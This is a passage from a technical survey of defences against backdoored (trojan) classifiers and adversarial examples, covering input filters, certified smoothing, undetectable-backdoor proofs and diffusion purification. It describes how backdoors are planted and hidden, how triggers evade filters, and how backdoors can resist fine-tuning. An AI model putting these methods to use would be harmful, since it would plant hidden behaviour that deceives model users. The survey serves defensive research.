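To find the region, Februus uses an existing method called GradCAM. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of feature maps $a_i$, which are coarse grids that record where in the picture the network has detected various features. GradCAM computes how much each map raises the score $y^c$ of the predicted class *c*, and adds up the maps with those weights:

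$$\alpha_i=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a_i^{kl}}, \qquad H(x)=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_i\alpha_i\,a_i(x)\Big)$$

Here *k* and *l* run over the positions in the grid and *Z* is the number of positions. Februus scales the heatmap *H* to lie between 0 and 1 and replaces every part of the image where *H* exceeds a threshold with a neutral colour. Leaving a hole in the image can reduce accuracy by up to 10 points, so a generative network fills it in. This network trains on unlabelled clean images with random holes, using one discriminator for the whole image and another for the repaired area.

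Doan and colleagues set the threshold once for each task so that it removed as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy below 2 per cent. Their triggers were everyday objects, including a flower, a Post-it note, a flag badge on a shirt and a facial tattoo.

| Dataset | Attack success, before and after | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy on repaired trigger inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
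| CIFAR-10 | 100%, 0.25% | 90.8%, 90.2% | 90.1% |
| German traffic signs | 100%, 0% | 96.8%, 95.1% | 96.6% |
| Belgian traffic signs | 100%, 0.12% | 97.0%, 95.6% | 97.0% |
| Faces | 100%, 0% | 91.9%, 91.8% | 91.8% |

The last column shows that the model usually recovered the right answer. The whole process added between 6 and 30 milliseconds per image.

These results are for a patch that works on any image. Februus did less well when the trigger worked only on the faces of 50 of the 170 people in the dataset. The attack's success rate fell from 98 to 15 per cent, and accuracy on the repaired images was 84 per cent. When a large note covered a quarter of a traffic sign, the attack succeeded only 2 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell to 81 per cent because the generative network had to fill in too much of the image.

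Doan and colleagues also tried to train a trojan model that would hide the trigger from GradCAM, by penalising the heatmap's size on trigger inputs. A weak penalty had little effect on Februus. A strong one lowered the model's accuracy and the attack's success, and left the model's average confidence below 20 per cent, which a user could notice. This is fairly encouraging, although there may be other ways to manipulate the heatmap.

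### Filters trained on the suspect model

In *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022) wanted a defence that did not depend on the trigger having a particular shape or being the same for every image. They trained a filter on clean, labelled images, using the suspect model to evaluate the filter's output.

Their variational filter is an autoencoder that has to squeeze each image *x* through a noisy internal code *z*. Write $\hat{x}$ for the filtered image, *y* for the correct label and $p_f$ for the suspect model's probabilities. The training loss is

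$$-\log p_f(y\mid\hat{x})+\lambda_1\|\hat{x}-x\|+\lambda_2\,D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards filtered images that the model still classifies correctly, and the second keeps them close to the originals. The third measures how far the distribution of codes for this image, *q*, departs from a fixed bell curve, *p*. Codes with the same distribution for every image would carry no information, so this term penalises the filter for each detail it preserves. This encourages the filter to drop details that help little with either recognition or reconstruction, which Do and colleagues hope will include the trigger.

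The adversarial filter is trained against a second network, which is trained to generate triggers that push the suspect model towards a randomly chosen class even after filtering. The filter learns to remove these triggers. Because it leaves out the compression term, it should discard less of the ordinary picture than the variational filter.

Do and colleagues tested both filters and Februus on five attacks. The BadNets and blended attacks used several triggers instead of one. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10.

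| Attack | No defence | Februus | Variational filter | Adversarial filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, several patches | 100% | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Blended noise | 100% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Blended pictures | 100% | 92.7% | 10.5% | 2.0% |
| Input-Aware | 99.4% | 49.5% | 3.1% | 5.3% |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.6% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Loss of clean accuracy | – | 27–56 points | 6–8 points | 4–6 points |

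Februus failed against most triggers that were not patches, as expected from its assumptions. Its loss of clean accuracy is much harder to explain, since Doan and colleagues reported a loss of less than 1 point on the same dataset. Do and colleagues say that Februus often removed parts of the object that the model needed. A different threshold might account for some of the gap, and Do and colleagues had less reason to tune a rival method than their own.

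The Input-Aware attack is the hardest test of whether a defender can find the trigger. A generator network computes a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image rarely works on another. Do and colleagues tried to reconstruct these triggers with an existing method and three of their own, and all four failed. The filters removed most of the attack's effect without identifying any trigger. They were less successful at restoring correct predictions, with accuracy on the filtered images about 12 points below the model's accuracy on clean images.

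Compression seems to have helped a good deal. Without the third term in the loss, the Input-Aware attack still succeeded 16 per cent of the time and the blended-picture attack 37 per cent.

To avoid the loss of clean accuracy, Do and colleagues also built a version that compares the predicted labels before and after filtering. It returns the original prediction if the labels agree and rejects the image if they differ. This resembles feature squeezing's detector, but with a learned filter as the squeezer. On CIFAR-10, the version with the adversarial filter missed 1 to 6 per cent of trigger inputs but rejected 8 to 9 per cent of clean images.

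Cleaning cannot work when the trigger is very large. With a 23×23 patch, which covers about half of a CIFAR-10 image, the variational filter still reduced the attack's success to 7 per cent, but accuracy on the cleaned images was 78 points below normal because most of the object was gone. Rejecting such images is better, and the comparison of labels caught 93 per cent of them.

The main experiments did not include an attacker who had prepared for the filters. Pang and colleagues' adapted version of IMC, which trained against a substitute autoencoder, suggests that such an attack is possible. The attack may be harder here because the defender trains the filter on the finished trojan model, after the attacker has lost control of the model.

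### Blurring in the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began its TrojAI research programme on trojan models in 2020 and later added competitions in which teams tried to disarm them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two simple input filters that a Boston University team used in the image round. One was Gaussian blurring. The other used a Fourier transform to split the image into wave patterns, deleted the finest waves and rebuilt the image from the rest.

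The team reasoned that triggers are high-frequency patterns, in which brightness changes sharply from one pixel to the next. This is true of some triggers and only partly true of others. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel leaves less than 0.1 per cent of the contrast in a checkerboard of one-pixel squares, but about 8.5 per cent if the squares are two pixels wide. The centre of a white 3×3 patch on a black background keeps nearly 80 per cent of its brightness, because blurring softens the edges of a solid patch much more than its middle.

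The report's chapter on mitigation gives no attack success rate or loss of accuracy for either filter. It does explain how the programme scored entries on trojan models:

$$\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. TrojAI calls this score "fidelity", but it doesn't measure how closely an attacked image resembles the original. On the June 2024 image track, pruning the model's weights scored 0.52, while a network that corrected the model's internal activations scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the source gives both figures). By the same formula, ShrinkPad with 4 pixels would score 0.96 against Li and colleagues' ordinary BadNets model and zero against the prepared one. These scores come from different models, so they can't be used to rank the methods,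 but the difference between the two ShrinkPad scores shows how much a good score can depend on the attacker being unprepared.

*Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), which introduced the Latent Backdoor attack, found that blurring lowered attack success faster than accuracy. Even so, blurring enough to bring attack success below 20 per cent left the model less than 65 per cent accurate.

*Checkerboard* (2026) tests the frequency argument on a trigger ideally suited to it, a faint pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. Blurring with a standard deviation of 1 or 2 pixels stopped the attack almost completely on CIFAR-10 and reduced its success rate to between 10 and 13 per cent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attack regained much of its effectiveness when the pattern used 2×2 blocks, though the attacker also changed the number of poisoned images and the strength of the trigger at test time.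 A filter designed with knowledge of the exact pattern estimated the checkerboard in each image and subtracted it, but the attack still succeeded 89 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 once the attacker doubled the trigger's strength.

### Triggers that are not patches

Some triggers have no edges to blur or region to cut out. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) use a slight, smooth distortion of the whole picture as the trigger. They choose random displacements at the points of a 4×4 grid, interpolate between them to get a displacement for every pixel, and apply the same distortion to each image they want to attack. The distortion only moves what is already in the picture, without adding a new pattern.

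Models trained in the usual way tended to learn small pixel artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran therefore added training images with other, random distortions and the correct labels, so that only the chosen warp would act as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time and clean accuracy was 94.2 per cent. People who inspected the images mistook 39 per cent of the warped ones for genuine, compared with 9 per cent of those with patches. The trigger also remained almost fully effective when Nguyen and Tran photographed the images on a screen, which changes pixel values far more than light noise does.

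A warp keeps the image close to the original without the fragility that many defences rely on. The filters of Do and colleagues still reduced WaNet's success on CIFAR-10 to 4 per cent or less. An autoencoder redraws every edge in the picture, which may disturb a distortion that lies mostly in the exact position of edges.

Reflections are another way to spread a trigger across an image. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020) imitates the physics of light on glass to add a faint second picture, as if the photograph had been taken through a window. In the TrojanZoo comparison, this attack survived resizing but usually failed after manifold projection. Although reflections are common in ordinary photographs, people noticed the added ones easily in Nguyen and Tran's test, taking only 2 per cent of the images with them for genuine.

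In text, a trigger can be a sentence structure. Suppose an attacker trains a film-review classifier to label any review positive if it opens with a clause beginning with "when". Replacing words elsewhere in the review would leave this trigger intact, and so would a paraphrase that kept the order of the clauses. A defender would have to change the grammar of every input to be sure of removing the trigger, which could alter the meaning. Reese and colleagues warn that triggers for large language models can be more abstract, such as a concept or the context of a conversation, with no fixed wording for a filter to remove.

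## Guarantees against trojans: noise in training and at test time

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof that makes no assumptions about the model, whereas none of the filters built against triggers has a proof. However, smoothing's proof doesn't rule out planted behaviour, because it only guarantees that the answer stays the same throughout a ball around the input, and that answer can be the one the attacker chose.

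A trojan model might label any CIFAR-10 image with an opaque 3×3 patch as a truck. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, no certified radius can exceed 1.91, but adding the patch to an image of a deer can move it by up to 5.2. The clean image may then be certified as "deer" and the triggered image as "truck", each with a radius of 1.91. The two balls don't overlap, so both certificates are correct even though the attack succeeds.

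An attacker who controls training may not need a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* gives the example of a company that supplies a tax authority with a fraud detector and secretly builds in a list of people whose returns always pass. Smoothing can't correct this if the company has corrupted the whole neighbourhood of each of these returns, and doing so would hardly change the model's average accuracy.

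### Smoothing the training process

A proof has to assume some limit on the attacker. One option is to assume that the attacker can change only a limited part of the training data and that the defender runs the training.

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, treated the whole process, from training a network to classifying one test image, as a single function. Its inputs are the training images, the training labels and the test image. Smoothing works for any function, so they added noise to all three inputs, trained a new network on each noisy copy of the data and took a vote. Labels are categories, so they used noise that either leaves a value alone or replaces it with another. The resulting certificate counts changes. The vote stays the same as long as

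$$\|\delta_1\|_0+\|\delta_2\|_0+\|\delta_3\|_0\le R$$

where $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$ are the attacker's changes to the training images, the training labels and the test image, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ is the number of values changed.

Wang and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks, each on a noisy copy of the same 100 handwritten digits. The digits were all ones or sevens in pure black and white, and the noise flipped each pixel and each label with a probability of 0.1. The smoothed classifier got 36 per cent of test images right with a guarantee against two changes in total. This guarantee doesn't cover even a one-pixel trigger in a single relabelled training image, which requires two changes in training and a third to put the trigger in the test image. With only two classes, a classifier that always answered "one" would be right about half the time, and no attack could change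 its answer. They concluded that such certificates are possible in theory but that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors.

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, used Gaussian noise and applied the certificate to the training images. Their method draws fresh noise for every training image, trains a model on the result, and repeats this many times. If the attacker adds a pattern $\delta_i$ to training image *i*, the vote on a given test input stays the same whenever

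$$\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2^2}<\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the radius formula from ordinary smoothing, except that $p_A$ and $p_B$ are now the probabilities that a model trained on noisy data predicts the top class and the runner-up. The left-hand side is the $\ell_2$ norm of all the changes to the training set taken together. If the attacker adds the same trigger δ to *r* images, that norm is $\sqrt{r}\,\|\delta\|_2$, so a trigger added to 100 images must have a tenth of the norm allowed for a trigger in one image.

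The certificate compares two training sets, one with the trigger pattern in some images and one without it. Within the bound, the models vote the same way on the test input whichever set they were trained on, even if the input contains the trigger, so they can't have learned anything from the pattern that changes their vote. But both sets contain the same labels, including any that the attacker changed, so the certificate does not cover harm from the false labels.

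Models trained on noisy images classify noise-free test images poorly, but Weber and colleagues note that drawing new noise for each test image would weaken the bound. They instead computed a hash, a short fingerprint, of each trained model's file and used it to determine one noise pattern, which that model adds to every input. The noise is therefore effectively part of the model. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20 to about 80 per cent.

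### How large a trigger the certificate covers

The main RAB experiments used three triggers: a one-pixel change, a four-pixel change, and a faint noise pattern over the whole image. The ranges in the table cover all three.

| Dataset | Models trained | σ | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, RAB | Correct on trigger inputs | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 0.5 | 93% | 93% | 40–41% | 23.1–24.1% |
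| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 59–61% | 57% | 43% | 24.1–24.5% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 0.2 | 93–95% | 92% | 30–39% | 9.2–15.9% |

The last two columns count only trigger inputs that had fooled an ordinarily trained model, so that model would score zero on them. The low clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 probably comes from the small training sets. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1 per cent of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data (60 and 50 images). Three existing defences, which remove suspicious training images but offer no certificate, gave fewer correct answers than RAB on CIFAR-10, but the best of them did better than RAB on the other two datasets.

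All the triggers had an L2 length of 0.1. In a colour image, that is enough to change each colour value of a single pixel by about 15 brightness levels out of 255. An opaque 3×3 patch can have an L2 length 52 times as large, and an attacker would have to make it about 98 per cent transparent to reduce that to 0.1.

The method can't be extended to cover the opaque patch either. With σ = 0.2 and 1,000 unanimous models, the largest possible radius is about 0.49, less than a tenth of the radius that can be needed to cover the patch in one training image. To cover an opaque patch in 50 images, about as many as Chen and colleagues poisoned, a defender with 1,000 models would need σ of about 15, which would completely obscure the images. As with ordinary smoothing, more votes would help little.

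RAB also requires more of the defender than an input transformation does. In the 2023 conference version, Weber and colleagues state that to get a certificate, the defender must control the training and know upper limits on the trigger's size and the number of poisoned images. Without the certificate, the defender only needs to control the training. So a user who has downloaded a finished model can't use RAB.

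The defender can avoid training hundreds of models by using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples. Weber and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate this classifier's smoothed vote exactly. With three neighbours, its predictions were correct and certified on 33 to 42 per cent of trigger inputs in a spam-detection dataset, but on less than 2 per cent in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

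### Later certificates for poisoned data

*BagFlip* argues that neither of these two methods can construct effective certificates. Its version of smoothing covers changes to the training features, the training labels and the test input, and the paper reports better results against backdoors than earlier methods.

*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) considers a different setting, in which the attacker has poisoned a pretrained language model and the defender fine-tunes it. The defender adds noise to the fine-tuning data and the test inputs. For changes within the certified radius, the smoothed model should give the altered text the same label that a cleanly trained model would give the original.

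*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies against changes to the training and test data together. It combines the effects of different kinds of noise in a single certificate, using the mathematics of differential privacy, which measures how much one person's data can affect a result. One version trains with noisy gradients. Another splits the training data into separate parts and trains a model on each, so a poisoned example can affect only one model's vote. Both add noise to the test input. The experiments again use MNIST and CIFAR-10.

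### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a user may be unable to find a backdoor by inspecting the finished model. In their definition, the attacker's training algorithm produces a two-class model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can turn any input into a nearby one that the model puts in the other class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell such a model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

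Their first theorem shows that an attacker can add a backdoor of this kind to a model produced by any training procedure, and that a user who can only submit inputs and see the answers can't detect it. The theorem assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is about the weakest assumption in cryptography.

The construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a small signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered and original models differ. Seeing many trigger inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee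 that the checker is hidden from a user who can read the model's weights.

The second theorem does cover a user who can see all the weights and the training data, but only for special kinds of network. The main one is a random Fourier feature network, which has one hidden layer of random weights that nobody trains:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

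Each hidden unit takes the inner product of the input and a random weight vector $g_i$, adds a random offset $b_i$ and applies a cosine. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the sign of the weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs gives the class. An honest trainer draws every entry of $g_i$ from a normal distribution. The attacker instead chooses a secret key *k* and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is almost exactly a whole number plus one half.

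Adding *k* to any input then shifts the phase of every cosine by half a turn plus some number of full turns, which reverses its sign. For example, a unit at 0.1 of a turn outputs 0.81. If the key shifts it by 3.5 turns, it outputs −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the predicted class flips.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of weights apart if at least one of two standard lattice problems is hard for quantum computers. Much post-quantum cryptography relies on lattice problems being hard. The proof also assumes that the total is never too close to zero on valid inputs. For inputs with *d* values, the attacker can choose any whole number *c* and use a key that changes at most $d^{1/c}$ values and has an L2 length of $2d^{1/(2c)}$. The attacker has to tamper only with the random numbers, so a user would still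 be exposed even if the trainer had to prove that it ran the right algorithm on the right data.

Unlike the signatures, this trigger is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker adds the key can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

The second theorem covers a setting very different from that of today's image classifiers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it applies to networks with a single hidden layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas a pretrained model has fixed weights with no such known distribution. The key's length also implies a typical change of at least 2 to each altered value, which exceeds the whole range of an image scaled from 0 to 1.

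*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) raises a more basic objection to this construction. It notes that Goldwasser and colleagues never compared the key with ordinary adversarial examples, and reports that an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the attacker who planted the backdoor. It also gives a construction for deep networks in which the key holder's advantage over such outsiders is provably exponentially large. Other researchers have used program obfuscation to plant undetectable backdoors in arbitrary networks, including language models, though the obfuscation is still impractical. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) turns the 2022 cosine construction into working code.

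A user might also hope that a little further training would wear a backdoor away. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can prevent this by building a network from three copies of the original and a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same, every gradient is zero and gradient descent changes nothing. (A user would presumably notice that training had no effect.)

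### Averaging over noise at test time

If a user can't find out whether a model has a backdoor, the alternative is to use every model in a way that would disable one. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's output over noisy copies of the input:

$$\tilde h(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,\big[h(x+t)\big]$$

Here *h* outputs a number between −1 and 1 instead of a class. This matters because a classifier has to jump from one class to another somewhere, so inputs near the jump will always have adversarial examples, while an average can change gradually everywhere. Write $f^*$ for the best possible predictor and $\|\cdot\|_1$ for the average absolute difference over all inputs. The theorem has two parts:

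$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|_2$$

$$\|\tilde h-f^*\|_1\le\|h-f^*\|_1+2L\sigma\sqrt d$$

The first part limits how far a trigger can move the output, and it holds for any *h*, even a malicious one. The second part limits the loss of accuracy. It requires that $f^*$ changes by at most *L* per unit of L2 distance and that the inputs are spread evenly over some region of finite volume. Photographs are far from evenly spread, but a user can measure the averaged model's accuracy on clean data instead of relying on this limit. The first part holds however the inputs are distributed.

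The sizes are discouraging for images, though. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with $L=d^{-3/4}$ and $\sigma=\epsilon d^{1/4}$, where ε is the model's original average error. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 0.1, σ is about 0.74, and the averaged model's error is at most 0.3. The best predictor would have to be extremely smooth, changing by no more than 0.13 between an all-black and an all-white image. Even so, the theorem keeps the output within 0.25 only for changes with an L2 length of up to 0.048, about a hundredth of what an opaque 3×3 patch can cause. (The constant $e\sqrt2$ is loose, and a sharper calculation would raise the limit about fivefold.)

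The defender must also guess how large the trigger is. If σ is much larger than the trigger, averaging disables the backdoor, but too much noise makes the model useless. An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger. This could work even for the signature backdoor, which is extremely brittle in its plain form. Changing a valid signature normally makes it invalid, so even faint noise should disable the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the attacker can add an error-correcting code, which recovers the signature from a damaged copy as long as the trigger is much larger than the noise.

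Averaging doesn't stop the company with the secret list either. Both parts of the theorem still hold for its model, because the wrong answer changes smoothly and one small region adds almost nothing to the average error.

### Correcting an answer from random points

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* defends against this attacker by querying the model at points far from the input. The paper compares this approach to washing hands, which removes germs without anyone having to find them first.

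The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute *x* + *y*, a user can pick a random number *u*, use the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then use it again to add the two results. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

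A similar trick works for a model that predicts a linear function. To find the answer at a suspicious input *x\**, the defender picks two random points on a line through *x\**, runs the model on both, and extends the straight line through the model's answers back to *x\**. The defender chooses the points so that each, taken alone, is an ordinary random input. An attacker can't have corrupted many such inputs without lowering the model's average accuracy, which the defender can check. The defender repeats the process and takes the median, so a few bad answers do no harm. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) contrast this global guarantee with smoothing's reliance on a single neighbourhood.

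The drawback is that linear extrapolation to the centre amplifies small errors. In a ball with many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to the surface, so two random points on a line from the centre are usually close together and far from the centre. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, they might lie at distances of 0.98 and 0.99. If the model's answer is 0.01 too high at the first point and 0.01 too low at the second, the estimate at the centre is wrong by 1.97.

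The paper proves that the approach works for three classes of function, provided that the correct labels are close to such a function and the inputs are spread evenly over a known region:

- **Linear functions.** If the model is within δ/(20*n*) of the correct answer on most inputs with *n* values, the method gets within δ of the ideal answer on every input, except with negligible probability. The number of queries does not depend on *n*, and the defender needs no labelled data. If the labels contain only harmless random noise, a second method that does use labelled data makes the error grow more slowly and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.
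- **Polynomials of degree *d*.** The defender queries *d* + 1 points on each line and fits a polynomial through the answers. Errors grow by a factor of up to about $(nd^2)^d$, ignoring constants.
- **Functions of yes-or-no inputs with only large Fourier coefficients.** A Fourier coefficient measures how closely the function follows the parity of some group of inputs. Any sufficiently accurate model must share the function's large coefficients, so the defender can find them by querying the suspect model and then re-estimate their values from clean data. This class includes shallow decision trees.

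In each case, the result is essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied. For some functions in the third class, producing it takes far less computation than the best known way to learn the function from scratch.

Image classifiers don't fit any of these classes. Random points in image space are visual static, which has no correct label, and the defender can't infer the model's answers there from its accuracy on photographs. The defender would have to query random photographs instead, but there is no known rule for working out the label of one photograph from the labels of several unrelated ones.

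The errors would also grow too large for practical use. With 3,072 values, the linear method needs a model about 61,000 times more precise than the answer it produces, and the proof for degree-2 polynomials needs one about four trillion times more precise. Much of this error growth is unavoidable for polynomials. The paper shows that, in a closely related setting, any method that only queries the model must amplify errors by a factor that rises as a power of *n*, with an exponent proportional to *d*. The paper leaves open whether any broad class of real-world data has the structure this kind of correction needs.

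## Diffusion purification against adversarial examples

The certificates in the previous sections cover only small changes to an image, so many researchers have gone back to cleaning inputs without a proof of robustness. Cleaning an input with a generative model before classification is called purification. Most of these researchers now use diffusion models, which produce far better images than MagNet's small autoencoders. On the standard CIFAR-10 test, the best-known diffusion purifier appeared to keep 71 per cent accuracy under attack in 2022, but better attacks have since reduced that to about 42 per cent.

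### Adding noise and removing it

To generate a new picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over 1,000 steps.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, started this process partway through, from the suspect image. Their method, DiffPure, first adds the amount of noise that belongs to a chosen step $t^*$:

$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t^*}}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t^*}}\;\varepsilon,\quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I)$$

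As in denoised smoothing, $\alpha_t$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the noise grows. The model then works back from step $t^*$ to step 0. At each step it predicts the noise, $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$, which gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Early estimates are blurry, so the method moves only a short way towards each one, usually adds a little fresh noise, and predicts again. The classifier receives the final image. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining.

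DiffPure adds noise meant to mask the perturbation, as randomised smoothing does, and then moves the image towards more typical images, as an autoencoder does. A diffusion model learns this correction at every distance from the manifold, whereas an autoencoder trained on one noise level learns it only close to the manifold.

DiffPure in this form has no certificate, because a certificate depends on counting votes over thousands of noisy copies and DiffPure classifies only one. Counting votes would not help much at the usual settings. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is step 100 of 1,000, which on the standard schedule means noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. At that level, even 100,000 unanimous votes certify an L2 radius of only 0.65, while a change of 8/255 to every value has an L2 norm of 1.74.

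The value of $t^*$ is hard to choose because too few noise steps may leave some of the perturbation in place, while too many destroy content that the classifier needs (*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, 2022). Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, illustrate the effect of too much noise with data clustered around −1 and +1 on a line. Suppose the denoiser returns every noisy point to the nearer cluster. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 carries a point from +1 past the midpoint about 2 per cent of the time, but with a standard deviation of 2 this happens 31 per cent of the time. When this happens to an image, the purified version looks natural but belongs to the wrong class. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images become more alike as noise is added, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular image keeps its class.

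### How the measured robustness fell

Attacking the whole system requires the gradient through every denoising step. Software normally stores all the intermediate results until it has computed the gradient. Each denoising step is a full pass through a large network, so storing the results of a hundred steps can take more memory than a graphics processor has.

Nie and colleagues computed gradients with the adjoint method, which uses little memory but is only approximate. They ran AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs little tuning, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and reported 70.6 per cent accuracy.

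Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a "surrogate" process that removes the same total noise in fewer, longer steps. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) notes that these gradients differ slightly from the exact ones. Lee and Kim used them in projected gradient descent (PGD), averaging over random draws with EOT. The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.8 per cent.

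Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient using gradient checkpointing, which saves only the image and the random noise at each denoising step. The method then works backwards through the steps, recalculating them one at a time and passing the gradient to the preceding step. GPU memory use stays the same regardless of the number of steps, but the attack takes about twice as long.

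All results below are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a perturbation limit of 8/255. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

| Evaluation | Attack | Gradient | Draws per prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 1 | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT | Surrogate | 1 | 90.1% | 46.8% |
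| Du and colleagues | APGD with EOT | Exact | 1 | 89.0% | 45.7% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD with EOT | Exact | 1 | 88.8% | 43.5% |
| Du and colleagues | APGD with EOT | Exact | 50 | 93.3% | 42.8% |
| Du and colleagues | PGD with EOT | Exact | 50 | 93.3% | 41.8% |

Du and colleagues ran 100 attack steps and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws. They tested 510 images, so the margin of error is about 4 points. Their single-draw results are only 1 to 3 points below Lee and Kim's, so the surrogate gradients seem to have been nearly good enough for this defence. Most of the drop since 2022 came from replacing the original attack.

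Exact gradients made much more difference against an older purifier based on an energy function, a learned score that is low for natural images. This purifier takes 1,500 small, noisy steps towards lower energy, and ordinary gradient calculations ran out of memory after 150. Accuracy under attack fell from 50 per cent with BPDA to 6 per cent with exact gradients.

Du and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 protected by DiffPure to 22 per cent on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported 41 per cent. Du and colleagues' test used only 100 images.

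DiffPure still provides some protection, since an undefended classifier would misclassify almost every adversarial example. But it is less robust than an adversarially trained network at the perturbation budget that network was trained for. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, the best adversarially trained network of the same type kept 66 per cent accuracy under PGD and 63 per cent under AutoAttack.

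### How randomness distorts the tests

Randomness can make a defence look stronger than it is, as the 2018 attacks showed, but it can also exaggerate the strength of an attack. An evaluator who stops at the first random draw on which the system makes a mistake is counting chance errors as successes for the attack.

Du and colleagues found signs of this in DiffAttack, an earlier attack under which DiffPure's reported accuracy was 46.9 per cent. When they ran DiffAttack and tested the resulting images with fresh noise, accuracy was 55.5 per cent for a single draw and 61.6 per cent when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 draws. They also repeated one of their own evaluations three times on 60 images. Accuracy ranged from 48 to 58 per cent with single draws and from 55 to 58 per cent with 50 draws.

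An evaluation can also fix the randomness. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, gave the attacker the exact random numbers that the purifier would use. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a discrete-step purifier kept 71.9 per cent accuracy under plain PGD and 59.3 per cent under PGD with EOT, but only 23.7 per cent when the attacker knew these numbers. A separate study that also fixed the randomness reported 16.8 per cent for diffusion purification.

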